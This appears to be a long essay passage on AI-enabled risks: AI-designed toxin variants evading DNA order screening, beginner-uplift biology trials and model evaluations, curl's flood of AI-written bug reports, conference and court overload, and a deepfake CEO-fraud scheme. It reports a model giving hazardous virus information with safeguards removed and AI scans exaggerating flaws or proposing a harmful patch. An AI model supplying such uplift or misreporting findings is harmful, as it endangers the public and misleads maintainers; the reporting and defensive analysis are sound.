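In June, two months after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that biological risks "may soon follow" those from hacking. His January essay had ranked the dangers by how much harm they could do, not by which would arrive first, so the two essays are consistent. He now wanted the US government to require outside testing of the most powerful models for biological and other dangers, and to have the power to block a release.

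### A fix for DNA screening

Laboratories usually order the genes they need from companies that make DNA. The customer sends the sequence as a string of letters, and many companies use software to compare it with sequences from known toxins and dangerous microbes. *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders* calls this stage a "key choke point" because it is where a digital design becomes physical.

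A gene tells a cell how to build a protein, and different sequences can sometimes produce proteins that work similarly. Biologists use AI to look for useful alternatives, such as a more stable version of a medicine. A team led by Microsoft researchers tested whether AI could also disguise a toxin from the software that screens DNA orders. They published the results in *Science* in October 2025, in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues).

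Researchers used AI to generate more than 75,000 variants of hazardous proteins and tested the sequences against the screening software that DNA companies use. WBHM's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows* reported that the software did not catch them consistently, and thousands got through. The team then worked with four DNA companies on updates before publishing, much as a security researcher works with a vendor on a zero-day. In a second trial, the updated tools caught 97% of the most dangerous sequences, according to GlobalSpec, an engineering news site. That figure excludes the less dangerous variants, so it does not show how much overall detection improved.

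Wittmann and colleagues kept the most sensitive data and code out of the published paper and left them with IBBIS, a biosecurity organisation in Geneva, which decides who may see them. The details of a disguised toxin could stay dangerous indefinitely, unlike those of a patched software flaw.

An attacker would risk being caught if he tried to exploit the remaining 3%. If he ordered 100 of the most dangerous designs, about three might pass, but the company would flag the other 97 and would have his name and address. Screening would protect people less well if he could first test his designs privately, which is a reason to control access to the data and tools.

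The researchers did all of this on computers and did not make the proteins, so nobody knows how many of the variants would have been poisonous. Some of the sequences the software missed, and many of those it caught, may have been harmless. The study also concerned individual proteins, which do not spread from person to person, so it does not directly test the kind of attack Amodei fears most.

### One careless supplier is enough

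When a DNA company updates its screening, the public gains little protection if customers can take rejected orders elsewhere, whereas a clinic that installs a software patch protects itself even if the clinic next door does not. When Amodei wrote his essay, no US federal rule required companies to screen orders. He cites a Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) study in which 36 of 38 suppliers fulfilled an order containing the sequence of the 1918 influenza virus, so a determined buyer refused by the other two could have gone to another supplier.

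This weakness is easier to repair than the patch gap in software because there are far fewer DNA suppliers than computer users, and a government could require every supplier in its country to screen orders. Suppliers in other countries would still need similar rules.

Screening also depends on knowing what to look for. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre, which collects scientists' reactions to new research, pointed out that existing software screens for known proteins of concern. Predicting which entirely new proteins would be dangerous is much harder. Attackers' tools are improving too. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, reports that AI agents have outperformed the typical expert in tests of designing DNA fragments and getting orders past screening.

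### Cheap designs and slow tests

AI can produce dangerous designs quickly. In 2022, Urbina and colleagues at a small American drug company reported switching software that normally avoids toxic molecules to searching for them. In under six hours, it proposed 40,000 molecules that it scored as highly toxic, including known nerve agents and new molecules. The company did not make any of them.

This resembles the search for software flaws, but a crash detector tests the real program, while the drug company's software could only predict what a molecule would do. Some predictions are wrong, and choosing the highest-scoring molecules from a large number of candidates tends to select those whose scores were too high. Someone would have to make the molecules to find out which ones worked.

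In 2025, researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford University used AI to design complete genomes for harmless viruses that infect only bacteria. They tested about 300 designs and 16 worked, which gives some idea of how often designs fail. This is an impressive success rate for a research team, but finding those 16 took a laboratory and people who knew how to run the tests.

An attacker has an even harder problem, because he cannot safely or legally test a weapon on people. In 1993 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which later killed 14 people with nerve gas on the Tokyo underground, sprayed anthrax bacteria over part of the city. The strain was harmless, and nobody is known to have caught the disease.

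An attacker also needs access to laboratories and sensitive materials, which OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* describes as a remaining barrier, though not an absolute one. Automation may reduce the need for manual skill. In *ABC-Bench* (2026), a set of biology tests for AI agents, an OpenAI model wrote instructions that a laboratory robot used to successfully join pieces of DNA. The robot did the manual work, but someone still had to provide the robot and the ingredients.

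### Trials with beginners

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of whether AI helps beginners in a laboratory. The trial took place in the summer of 2025 with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. All of them could use the internet, and half could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters against dangerous requests switched off.

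The participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. They worked alone, using a harmless virus, on tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. They received safety training but no other instruction, and had to work out which materials to request.

Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three main tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. AI seemed to help with parts of the work, though. In the AI group, 69% succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55% of the others, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also finished that task about six days sooner and got further through most of the procedures. But in another task the models often gave the wrong genetic sequences and materials. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

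So few people finished that the main result is weak evidence about small or moderate effects. Hong and colleagues combined the evidence from all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have cut the chance of success by about a quarter, or it might have more than doubled it. The trial makes a very large benefit unlikely, at least for beginners using the models of mid-2025, which are now well behind the best.

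The trial was easier in some respects than a real attack, because an attacker would have to find a laboratory and buy materials without arousing suspicion. But an attacker could also take longer than the trial's eight weeks and might already have some training, which would make the work easier than it was in the trial.

AI helps beginners much more with work they can do on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that beginners with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. The 57 participants worked through eight sets of biology problems, some of which required programming. Models also do well on questions about laboratory work. On one test of how to fix failed virus experiments, the leading model answered 43.8% of questions correctly, compared with 22.1% for virologists working in their own specialities. Even when a model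 can give the right answer, a beginner evidently cannot always carry it out, perhaps because the beginner does not notice what has gone wrong or describes it badly to the model.

The difference between planning and doing also explains some of the disagreement about how dangerous models are. Amodei wrote that by mid-2025 models might be doubling or tripling the chance of success in several relevant areas. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which compares trials in this field, lists a result in that range for Claude Opus 4, 2.53 times, which Anthropic obtained by grading written plans. It also lists two small laboratory trials from 2025. One, with eight people, found no evidence that AI helped. The other, with ten, tended to favour AI but was too small to be conclusive.

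Newer evidence is thin. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) described a trial in which beginners had five hours to plan how to reconstruct a dangerous virus, using either Reflection's new model, Beam, or Kimi K3, an existing Chinese model. Reflection concluded that neither model gave beginners material help, but the trial can't support that conclusion because it was too small for statistical significance and compared the models with each other rather than with having no AI. Reflection has begun laboratory trials for more capable models, and these trials should be more informative.

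### What the labs now assume

AI companies already treat their best models as dangerous in biology, despite the weak laboratory results. Anthropic assumes Claude Opus 5 could help people make known chemical or biological weapons, but does not assume it has reached the next level, which covers new weapons. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August update* treats two models as "High" in both biology and hacking.

These ratings are partly precautionary, like the stricter safeguards of 2025, because waiting for a successful trial of a real weapon would mean waiting for a crime. But outsiders have reason to ask how good the underlying tests are. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* explains that the open question for Anthropic is now whether a model can replace expert researchers or greatly speed up their work. It found that Anthropic last introduced a new automated test for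 this in May 2026, and it called for more trials with people and for independent risk assessments.

SecureBio, a non-profit that works on preventing pandemics, tested an OpenAI model for its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* and found that limited judgement held the model back. With the outer safeguards removed, the model still occasionally gave potentially hazardous information, such as an analysis of how different mutations might affect a virus's ability to cause a pandemic.

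An attacker might also use AI tools other than chatbots. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* distinguishes chatbots, which can explain and troubleshoot procedures, from specialised design tools, which people would need to create dangerous new organisms. The distinction is fading as AI agents learn to operate the design tools for their users.

### From the first cases to a vaccine

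If an attack succeeds, a vaccine is the nearest thing to a software patch. Before Covid-19, the fastest vaccine to be developed was the one for mumps in the 1960s, which took about four years. The first Covid vaccines took less than a year.

| Date | Event | Days since the genome became public |
|---|---|---|
| 11 January 2020 | Scientists in China publish the virus's genome | 0 |
| 16 March 2020 | The first volunteer receives Moderna's vaccine | 65 |
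| 2 December 2020 | Britain authorises the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine | 326 |
| December 2021 | Just over half the world's people have had a dose | About 700 |

Moderna settled on its vaccine design within two days of seeing the genome. Testing the vaccine and preparing to produce it took nearly all the remaining time, so a model that designed vaccines instantly would have saved almost no time. A software maker can test a patch on copies of its program in an afternoon, but vaccine researchers have to wait to see which trial participants fall ill. Delivery was also slow, and by December 2021 only about 6% of people in low-income countries had received a dose.

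CEPI, an international body that funds vaccine research, wants a vaccine to be ready for initial authorisation within 100 days after a new pandemic threat is identified. The G7 governments backed the goal in 2021. The plan depends on advance work, such as testing prototype vaccines against whole families of viruses and keeping factories ready. Barnsley and colleagues estimated in *The Lancet Global Health* in 2024 that a Covid vaccine within 100 days would have prevented more than eight million deaths.

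Even that would have left people unprotected for a long time. Day 100 would have fallen on 20 April 2020, when Covid had already killed more than 150,000 people, and making and delivering billions of doses would have taken more time. An attacker could make the first 100 days worse by releasing an agent in several cities at once.

The 100 days also begin only when scientists have identified the threat. The first known Covid patients fell ill in December 2019, about a month before the genome was public. If infections double every five days, a month's delay means 64 times as many people are infected when the response begins. Detecting an outbreak ten days sooner would cut that number by three quarters.

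Doctors usually notice a new disease when several patients have the same unusual illness. This can fail badly when an infection takes a long time to cause symptoms. HIV, for example, had been spreading for decades before doctors described AIDS in 1981. Laboratories can search sewage or samples from travellers for genetic material that is becoming more common, without waiting for anyone to fall ill. Searching for every possible agent costs more than searching for a known one, and someone still has to decide whether an unfamiliar sequence is dangerous enough to raise an alarm.

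### Cleaning the air

Some defences work before anyone knows what the pathogen is. A good air filter removes small particles whether they carry influenza, measles or an engineered virus. It can therefore slow an airborne outbreak even in the weeks before anyone notices it.

The table shows the number of new infections in a single round, starting from one person, if various measures prevent some of the transmission. It assumes that without these measures each infected person infects three others, and that each round of infection takes five days. It ignores the immunity people gain after infection, which would slow the largest outbreaks.

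| Transmission prevented | People each case infects | New infections in the round at day 50 | New infections in the round at day 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 59,000 | 3.5 billion |
| One third | 2 | 1,000 | 1 million |
| Half | 1.5 | 58 | 3,300 |
| 70% | 0.9 | Fewer than 1 | Fewer than 1 |

Preventing more than two thirds of transmission would end this outbreak without a vaccine. Preventing half would not end it, but far fewer people would be infected when a vaccine developed in 100 days was ready. Air cleaning and fast vaccines therefore work much better together than either does alone.

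Filters may not achieve such large reductions by themselves. In 2021 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention tested two portable air cleaners in a simulated meeting room. The cleaners cut the particles reaching dummy listeners by up to 65%, and by up to 90% when all the dummies wore masks. Another study that year found 48% fewer Covid cases in primary schools in the US state of Georgia that had improved ventilation and added filters than in schools that had done neither. The schools that made these changes may also have been more careful in other ways. People also infect each other at home and on buses, where a school's filters do not help, and no filter stops a disease that spreads by touch or through food.

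### Whether defence can catch up

The most systematic argument that attackers lead is *Exploring the Offense-Defense Balance of Biology*, a 2025 study by Aveggio and colleagues at the research organisation RAND. According to the summary in *Asymmetries in Biosecurity*, the study identifies five asymmetries and judges that four favour attackers. Pathogens spread faster than people can develop and deliver treatments. Making a pathogen might cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, while vaccines, stockpiles and staff cost billions. An attacker can choose any of more than 1,500 known human pathogens, or a modified version, while defenders must prepare for all of them. An attacker can fail many times, but a single failure by defenders could be catastrophic. The fifth asymmetry, access to money, equipment and open research, favours defenders, though that advantage may shrink as biotechnology becomes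 cheaper.

The argument about speed is the strongest, and the Covid timetable supports it. The comparison of costs is less convincing. If an attack costs $500,000 and the defence costs $5 billion, defenders spend $10,000 for every dollar the attacker spends. But the attacker's figure covers making a pathogen and leaves out failed attempts and the cost of staying hidden. Defenders' spending on vaccine factories and clean air also protects people from natural outbreaks, which will happen whether or not anyone attacks.

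Failure also has worse consequences for a biological attacker than for a hacker. He may infect himself, use up materials that are hard to replace or attract a supplier's attention. One of these mistakes may be enough for the police to find him. A contagious weapon could kill the people he wants to protect, which should deter many governments and political groups, though not someone who wants to kill indiscriminately.

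The large number of pathogens matters most when each needs its own vaccine. Defences that work against many pathogens avoid much of this problem, just as a formal proof can rule out a whole class of software errors at once. *Asymmetries in Biosecurity* recommends investing in such defences and speeding up vaccine approval. Stocks of good masks would also help, especially for the hospital staff and power-station workers who have to keep going to work during an outbreak.

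AI can speed up some of this work, and OpenAI has a programme for that purpose called Rosalind Biodefense. The essay *You don't understand the offense-defense balance pt 1* cites it as an example of trying to help defence advance faster than attack. Amodei thinks better technology could eventually shift the balance towards defenders. Until then, he expects society to rely mainly on preventing attacks, including through safeguards on AI models. An open-weight model as capable as today's best would weaken that protection.

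Defenders could start on much of this now, because filters, masks and DNA screening already exist. But the people who would pay for them often receive only a small share of the benefit. A school that buys air cleaners also protects its pupils' grandparents, who do not contribute to its budget. Governments could require cleaner air through building rules, as they require safe drinking water. If those rules applied only to new buildings, however, most classrooms would go without filters for decades.

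## Bug reports, research papers and proofs: when reviewers cannot keep up

Most people who send bug reports to software projects or papers to conferences mean no harm, but they can still overwhelm reviewers if AI makes reports and papers much easier to write than to check.

### The curl bug bounty

curl, the data-transfer tool in which Claude Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw, has perhaps 30 billion installations in phones, cars, televisions and other devices. Daniel Stenberg founded the project and still leads it, with a security team of seven. In April 2019 curl introduced a bug bounty, a reward for anyone who reports a real vulnerability. It came to pay about $500 for a minor flaw and almost $5,000 for a serious one.

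The curl project had received 477 reports by October 2024, fewer than two a week, according to *curl bug-bounty stats* (Stenberg, 2024). About 15% described real vulnerabilities, 19% described ordinary bugs, and 65% described neither. The bad reports did little harm because the team could reject most of them within minutes. Stenberg was more worried about long, well-written reports of flaws that did not exist, because someone had to study those before rejecting them.

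Language models made that kind of report easy to produce. In May 2025 Stenberg announced that curl would immediately ban anyone who submitted "AI slop", or worthless AI-generated material. He added that the team had never seen a valid security report made with AI (quoted in Willison, 2025). By July only about 5% of that year's reports had turned out to describe genuine vulnerabilities.

Stenberg (2025) estimated in *Death by a thousand slops* that each report occupied three or four people for 30 minutes to three hours each, or 1.5 to 12 hours of work in total. The team was handling 20 reports for every real vulnerability. Some members had only three hours a week for curl, so one convincing fake could take up all their curl time for the week.

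The bounty encouraged people to send reports that were unlikely to succeed. The average reward had been $1,220, so a report with a 5% chance of success was worth about $60 to its sender, far more than it cost to ask a chatbot for one. HackerOne, the website that handled the reports, lowered the reputation scores of people who sent bad ones, but they could open new accounts. curl ended the bounty in January 2026. According to TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*, the project had concluded that rewards gave people too much incentive to invent problems.

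### Better reports, more work

The reports then improved quickly. In April 2026, Stenberg (2026) wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* that the share of reports describing real vulnerabilities had recovered to 15% or 16%, although almost every report now involved AI. Ending the bounty may have driven away some people who only wanted money. But the maintainers of more than two dozen other projects told Stenberg that they were seeing the same trend, which suggests that the main cause was better AI. Stenberg also attributed the improvement to better tools, rather than to anything the project had changed.

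| Period | Reports to curl | Real vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| April 2019 to October 2024 | Fewer than 2 a week | 15% |
| First half of 2025 | About 2 a week | 5% |
| Spring 2026 | About twice the 2025 rate | 15% to 16% |
| Anthropic's scan, November 2026 | 45 in one email | 11% |

The maintainers now had more work. They could no longer reject most reports in minutes. For each real vulnerability, they had to judge its severity, write a patch, work out when the flaw had entered the code and publish an explanation. By May, more than one report was arriving each day. Stenberg's *The pressure* (2026) describes how he spent almost all his time on them, and how his wife had raised concerns about his working hours for the first time. In one week of October, about ten reports arrived each day.

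The November scan came from a service that Anthropic runs for open-source projects, which curl had asked to join. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, reports that the maintainers confirmed five of the 45 claimed vulnerabilities and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Three were not bugs at all. The last was exactly backwards, and the patch it proposed would have created the vulnerability it warned about. The service had therefore found something worth fixing in 41 cases out of 45 but had usually exaggerated its importance. (curl had also become stricter about what it counted as a vulnerability, so the 11% is not fully comparable with earlier figures.)

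Many AI-written reports describe a combination of settings that does cause an error but that nobody is likely to use. A machine can confirm the error, but deciding whether it could hurt anyone requires knowing how people use curl.

The team can't ignore the reports, because some describe real vulnerabilities. One revealed curl's first high-severity flaw since 2023, and the project brought its October release forward by a few weeks to fix it. By mid-November, Stenberg had counted 81 confirmed vulnerabilities for 2026, more than the bounty had produced in its first five and a half years.

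Some people who send bug reports do much of the checking and fixing themselves. The security startup AISLE has found 35 published vulnerabilities in curl over about a year. In *A curl audit by Aisle* (2026), Stenberg praises the company's accurate findings and the skilled people behind them, and notes that its staff have written several dozen changes to curl's code. A sender like this makes far less work for the maintainers than one who pastes in hundreds of lines from a chatbot.

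For everyone else, curl has tried limiting submissions. It took no vulnerability reports in July. In October it limited each contributor to two open proposals for code changes at a time, as Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026* explains. Since 26 October it has also asked people to report minor and moderate flaws in public so that outsiders can help assess and fix them, which spreads the work among more people but does not reduce it. Stenberg acknowledges in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026) that public reporting gives attackers slightly longer to exploit a flaw, so curl keeps reports of serious flaws private.

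### When a queue starts to grow

Checking work can cost hundreds of times as much as producing it. Stenberg (2026) quotes an example from the company Contrast Security in the October slides *High volume AI vulnerability reports*. An AI scan of a large business application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Reviewing them at 30 minutes each cost $128,000 in labour, before any fixes.

Suppose five maintainers can each spend ten hours a week checking bug reports, and each report takes an hour. At first, 40 reports arrive each week and 15% are valid, so the team finds six real flaws and has ten hours to spare. Then AI makes reports easier to write, and 100 arrive each week, of which 10% are valid. These include ten real flaws, but the team can check only half of the reports and finds five, one fewer than before. After ten weeks, 500 reports are waiting, and a new one will wait ten weeks to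 be checked.

A team falls behind whenever:

reports per week × hours per report > hours available

This formula does not include the share of reports that are valid. Even if all 100 reports were valid, the team would still fall behind, and it would have many more flaws to fix. This is roughly why better reports did not solve curl's problem.

One remedy is to charge senders a fee, say $50, and refund it if the report is valid. A sender who is right 80% of the time would lose an average of $10 per report, while one who is right 2% of the time would lose $49. The fee might deter 60 of the 90 invalid reports each week, but it might also deter two of the ten valid ones because their senders can't or won't pay.

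The team could instead require a working demonstration, such as a file that makes the program crash. Suppose this stops as many reports as the fee and halves the time each check takes, because a maintainer can start by running the demonstration. A third option is an automatic filter that tests each report first. Suppose it rejects 80% of the invalid reports and 10% of the valid ones.

| Rule | Reports to check each week | Hours needed | Real flaws found each week |
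|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 | 5 |
| Refundable fee | 38 | 38 | 8 |
| Working demonstration | 38 | 19 | 8 |
| Automatic filter | 27 | 27 | 9 |

All three rules cut the work to less than the 50 hours available, but under each one reviewers miss one or two real flaws a week. With the filter, it's possible that nobody will ever notice the missed flaws.

They also differ in how well they would keep working as AI improves. Writing a demonstration used to be one of the hardest parts of reporting a flaw, but Stenberg's *ignore the slop* (2026) says it is now "just a prompt or two". If 200 reports a week arrived, all with demonstrations, the team would again need 100 hours. The filter would pass 54 of them, slightly too many for the team. A fee should work for longer, because the sender pays the same however good the model is. Stenberg considered one in 2025 but thought it would be hostile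 for a project that tries to be open to everyone, and neither curl nor HackerOne had a way to collect it.

None of these rules helps with repairs. If each fix takes five hours, repairing the nine flaws found with the filter adds 45 hours of work a week to the 27 hours of checking. Anthropic's backlog of confirmed but unpatched flaws shows how far repairs can fall behind checking.

### STOC's new rules

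STOC, one of the leading conferences in theoretical computer science, drew about 800 submissions in both 2025 and 2026. In November 2026, its public list for 2027 showed 1,665 submissions. If three members of the 99-person selection committee read each paper, each member would have about 50 to read, compared with about 24 for 800 submissions, though outside reviewers share the work.

STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* notes that submissions also rose at other conferences, by 50% at one theory conference, by 66% at another, and from 20,000 to 60,000 in a year at ICLR, a large machine-learning conference. AI now lets people solve important open problems without understanding them, and this worried the committee more than fraud or false results. These people may be unable to explain why the problem matters, what the proof does or what to try next.

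One new rule limits each author to five submissions. An author with eight papers must now decide which three to leave out, so the committee doesn't have to. But the author can send those three to another conference, where other reviewers will have to read them. The limit also doesn't stop a thousand newcomers from submitting one paper each. CVPR, a computer vision conference, also limits submissions by newcomers. In 2027, each author may submit up to 25 papers there, but only one on which no author has the publication record to serve as a reviewer.

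STOC also makes all submissions public, with the authors' names on them. Careless authors now risk public embarrassment, so they have more reason to check a proof before submitting it. Reviewers can also give a public paper to an AI model without breaching confidentiality. But the risk of embarrassment does little to deter someone with no reputation in the field, just as a lower score on HackerOne did not deter people who could open new accounts. And reviewers who know the authors' names may favour famous authors.

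The most unusual rule requires an author to explain the work in a video of 20 to 30 minutes. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* allow AI to help with the slides, but a human author has to give the talk and be visible in the recording. Reviewers need not watch the video, but they may reject a paper because of a poor talk alone. If all 1,665 papers came with a 25-minute video, the recordings would total almost 700 hours. STOC treats a paper without a video as withdrawn, so the final number of submissions may be lower.

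The video is a kind of working demonstration of the author's understanding. It should be harder to automate than a written explanation because a person has to spend time on it. An author could still memorize a script written by AI, and a recording can't answer a reviewer's questions. The rule may also count against good researchers who speak badly on camera.

The committee has also made authors responsible for clear writing. Under STOC's call for papers, it may reject a paper without full review if the main ideas are hard to find in the first 12 pages. Ma observed that every reader has to reconstruct an author's argument, so an author who spends ten extra hours on a clearer explanation may save 20 readers two hours each.

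Reviewers may use AI too, for example to check proofs or search for earlier work. This could shorten each review, though the committee expects reviewers to form their own judgement. The committee describes all the rules as experiments. Submissions have more than doubled despite the rules, but they might have grown even more without them. The organisers of FOCS, another leading theory conference, are asking researchers about possible changes to its review process in a survey by Rabani and colleagues that closes in January 2027.

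### Invented citations in court

Courts have a similar problem, although checking whether a cited case exists is much simpler. In 2023 two New York lawyers filed a document that cited six court decisions invented by ChatGPT. The opposing lawyers could not find the cases, and the judge imposed a $5,000 fine. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions about AI-invented material. It had passed 500 entries by November 2025 and was growing by a few a day. At just two a day, it would have passed 1,200 by December 2026.

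Anyone with a legal database can find out in a few minutes whether a case exists. But a judge who can't trust the lawyers has to look up every citation, and the other side's client may have to pay for the same work. Fines shift some of this cost to the lawyer who didn't check. They should work better than HackerOne's reputation scores, because a lawyer has a licence to lose and can't just open a new account. It is harder to catch a lawyer who cites a real case for something it did not decide, because someone has to read the case.

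### Proofs that a computer has checked

Mathematicians can use the same kind of proof assistant that checks proofs about software. It can check correctness almost perfectly, but reviewers still have work to do.

In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven Millennium Prize problems, each with a $1 million reward. About 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (2026). They proved that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds, or "blow up", when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

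An argument over credit followed. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing about his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work. Buckmaster had also used OpenAI's coding tool in the preceding two months, but the company says his prompts could not have influenced its model. A proof checker can't settle the dispute because it only tests whether a proof is valid. To establish where the idea came from, someone would have to examine emails and computer records and ask the people involved what they remember.

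In November Buckmaster and Alpöge released a proof, also written with a lot of help from AI, that blow-up can occur without any outside force driving the fluid towards infinite speed. This is a stronger result, which Terence Tao (2026) discusses in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity...*. A computer can check both proofs, but mathematicians have to decide how much the difference between them matters and which ideas will be useful for other problems.

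Yang–Mills theory describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. In October OpenAI released a computer-checked proof that the pure quantum version of the theory is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. This is half of another Millennium Prize problem. The other half, the mass gap, was still open in late November.

Five outside experts examined the Yang–Mills proof and accepted it in November. A machine had already checked the reasoning, but people had to judge whether the formal statement describes the theory physicists mean, as they do with a software specification. In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (2026), Douglas, Gross and colleagues also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier human work the proof relies on.

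These were famous problems, so experts were eager to study the answers, but an ordinary paper has to compete for attention. A computer could produce correct proofs forever, starting with 2 + 3 = 5 and 2 + 4 = 6, and almost none would be worth reading. curl's maintainers face a similar problem when a report describes a real error that will never affect anyone.

Suppose a reviewer spends half her time checking whether papers are correct and the other half deciding whether they matter. A perfect proof checker would let her handle twice as many papers. If submissions triple, as they did at ICLR, she will fall behind again.

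### Overload without an attacker

AI has created the same problem for reviewers and the targets of hackers by making it easier to produce things that they must use their own resources to deal with.

But a reviewer's mistakes usually do less damage than a defender's. If STOC accepts a weak paper, it wastes a place in the programme, and if it rejects a good one, the authors can submit it elsewhere. A company that overlooks one serious vulnerability may lose control of its network. Reports to curl are an exception among these examples, because an attacker may exploit a real flaw while the report about it waits in the queue.

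Automatic checks help an attacker find the one attempt that works, but reviewers can also use them to reject worthless submissions. As senders start running the same checks, fewer submissions will be wrong, but more will be correct and unimportant, and people will have to judge those.

The largest difference is that most senders will follow reasonable rules, such as a pause in submissions, which a criminal with an exploit would ignore. When curl stopped taking vulnerability reports in July, Stenberg recalls that only one arrived, at his private email address. The maintainers took holidays and caught up on other work.

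Rules that depend on cooperation will work less well against people who profit from cheating. A paper mill could pay someone to be the named author and read out a script for 20 minutes. If that became common, STOC's committee would have to expect, as security teams do, that its opponents will adapt to each new rule.

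## Cloned voices and faked video

STOC's video rule relies on the person in the recording being the author. AI can now copy a face and a voice, which weakens that kind of evidence, and criminals use these copies, known as deepfakes, to pose as people their victims trust. Palmer (2026) dates the term to 2017 in *The Hundred Million Dollar Heist and the Growing Problem of Deepfake Attacks*.

### What a convincing copy needs

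A voice clone is an AI imitation of one person's voice that can speak any text. In January 2023 Microsoft researchers presented a system that needed only three seconds of recorded speech to make one. Microsoft did not release it, but three years later the Chinese company Alibaba published an open-weight speech model that also works from three seconds of speech, which is shorter than many voicemail greetings.

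Good voice clones are also cheap and easy to make. Nadine Lavan of Queen Mary University of London, who led the 2025 study *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, said the clones had taken a few minutes of recordings, little expertise and almost no money. Companies that sell voice cloning could demand proof of consent, but Consumer Reports, an American consumer group, examined six products in 2025 and found that four had no meaningful safeguard against cloning someone's voice without permission.

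In 2024 Microsoft researchers described a system that produces video of a talking face from one photograph and a sound recording. It runs on a single desktop graphics card at up to 40 frames a second, which is fast enough for a live call.

A video call is a weak test of identity. The US Department of Justice alleges a payroll fraud in which managers at a telecommunications company kept collecting the salary of an employee who had left in 2020. When the personnel department asked to see the employee on video, the managers allegedly produced an impostor who used AI to appear with the employee's face. According to Information Age's *CEO deepfakes used to steal $190 million* (2026), an employee of a multinational company sent criminals about 40 million Australian dollars in early 2024 after a video call with a fake finance chief.

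### A fraud in four steps

In *Three Foreign Nationals Arrested And Charged With Scheme To Use Super Intelligence* (5 November 2026), the US Department of Justice announced charges against three men accused of taking about $129 million from companies by impersonating chief executives and lawyers. ("Super intelligence" is the US administration's name for AI.) No court has tried the case, and lawyers for one of the men deny the charges, so the details below are the prosecutors' account.

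Brinsa's *Deepfakes Don't Wire Money* describes one attempt, drawing on the indictment. On 8 October 2024 an employee at a New York investment bank received an email that seemed to come from the chief executive, asking for help with a deal. It arrived through an electronic signature service, with a nondisclosure agreement and the name of an outside lawyer to call. The group usually followed up with a phone or video call, using AI to imitate the chief executive's voice and sometimes his face. The fake chief executive then sent the employee to the lawyer, another member of the group, who eventually explained where to send the money.

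The group generally used the names of real lawyers at real firms, so an employee who looked one up would have found nothing wrong. One of the accused allegedly kept a handwritten script for these calls. If an employee asked whether any colleagues had signed the agreement, he was to reply that the chief executive had expected the question and that nobody else had signed yet. That answer would have made talking to a colleague feel like going behind the boss's back.

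The employee authorised a payment, and the group hoped to get about $2.85 million. But the bank's back office, which processes payments, stopped it for reasons not given in the indictment. A month later, a bank in Rhode Island lost about $2.68 million to the same method.

| Step | Why it was convincing | A check that could have stopped it |
|---|---|---|
| Email from the "chief executive" | It came through a signature service, with a legal agreement | Ask the chief executive in a new message, not a reply |
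| Call with the cloned voice | It sounded like the boss | Hang up and dial a number the company already has |
| Call with the "lawyer" | The lawyer and the firm existed | Ring the firm's main number and ask for the lawyer |
| Payment | An employee with the authority to pay approved it | Have someone who was not on the calls confirm the account |

People can carry out all of these checks without judging whether a voice is real. In *A fake CEO, then a fake lawyer*, Heaton (2026) argues that the fraud succeeded because companies accepted a convincing voice as authorisation for a payment, and that the fakes did not have to be perfect.

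### Can people or software hear the difference?

*VIPBench* (2026) asked 1,290 listeners whether two recordings came from the same person. Listeners said yes about 59% of the time when one recording was real and the other was a clone of that speaker, and 27% of the time when the clone was of somebody else. *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025) found a higher rate, about 80%, for clones of the same speaker. The two studies used different recordings, so the lower figure does not mean that clones have got worse.

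Listeners are not much better at telling whether a voice is artificial. In Barrington and colleagues' study, they correctly identified AI voices about 60% of the time. *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026) used 16 excerpts from simulated scam calls, and participants did worse on average than chance. They listened for pauses, hesitation and emotion, which AI can now imitate, and they often mistook real people for machines. Brief training may not help. In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, it changed how listeners' brains responded to fake speech but did not make them better at recognising it.

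Most of these experiments used strangers' voices, and people may do better with a voice they know well, such as a partner's. That may not help an accounts clerk who has heard the chief executive only at company meetings. The clerk also has a harder task than the participants, who knew that some of the voices were fake.

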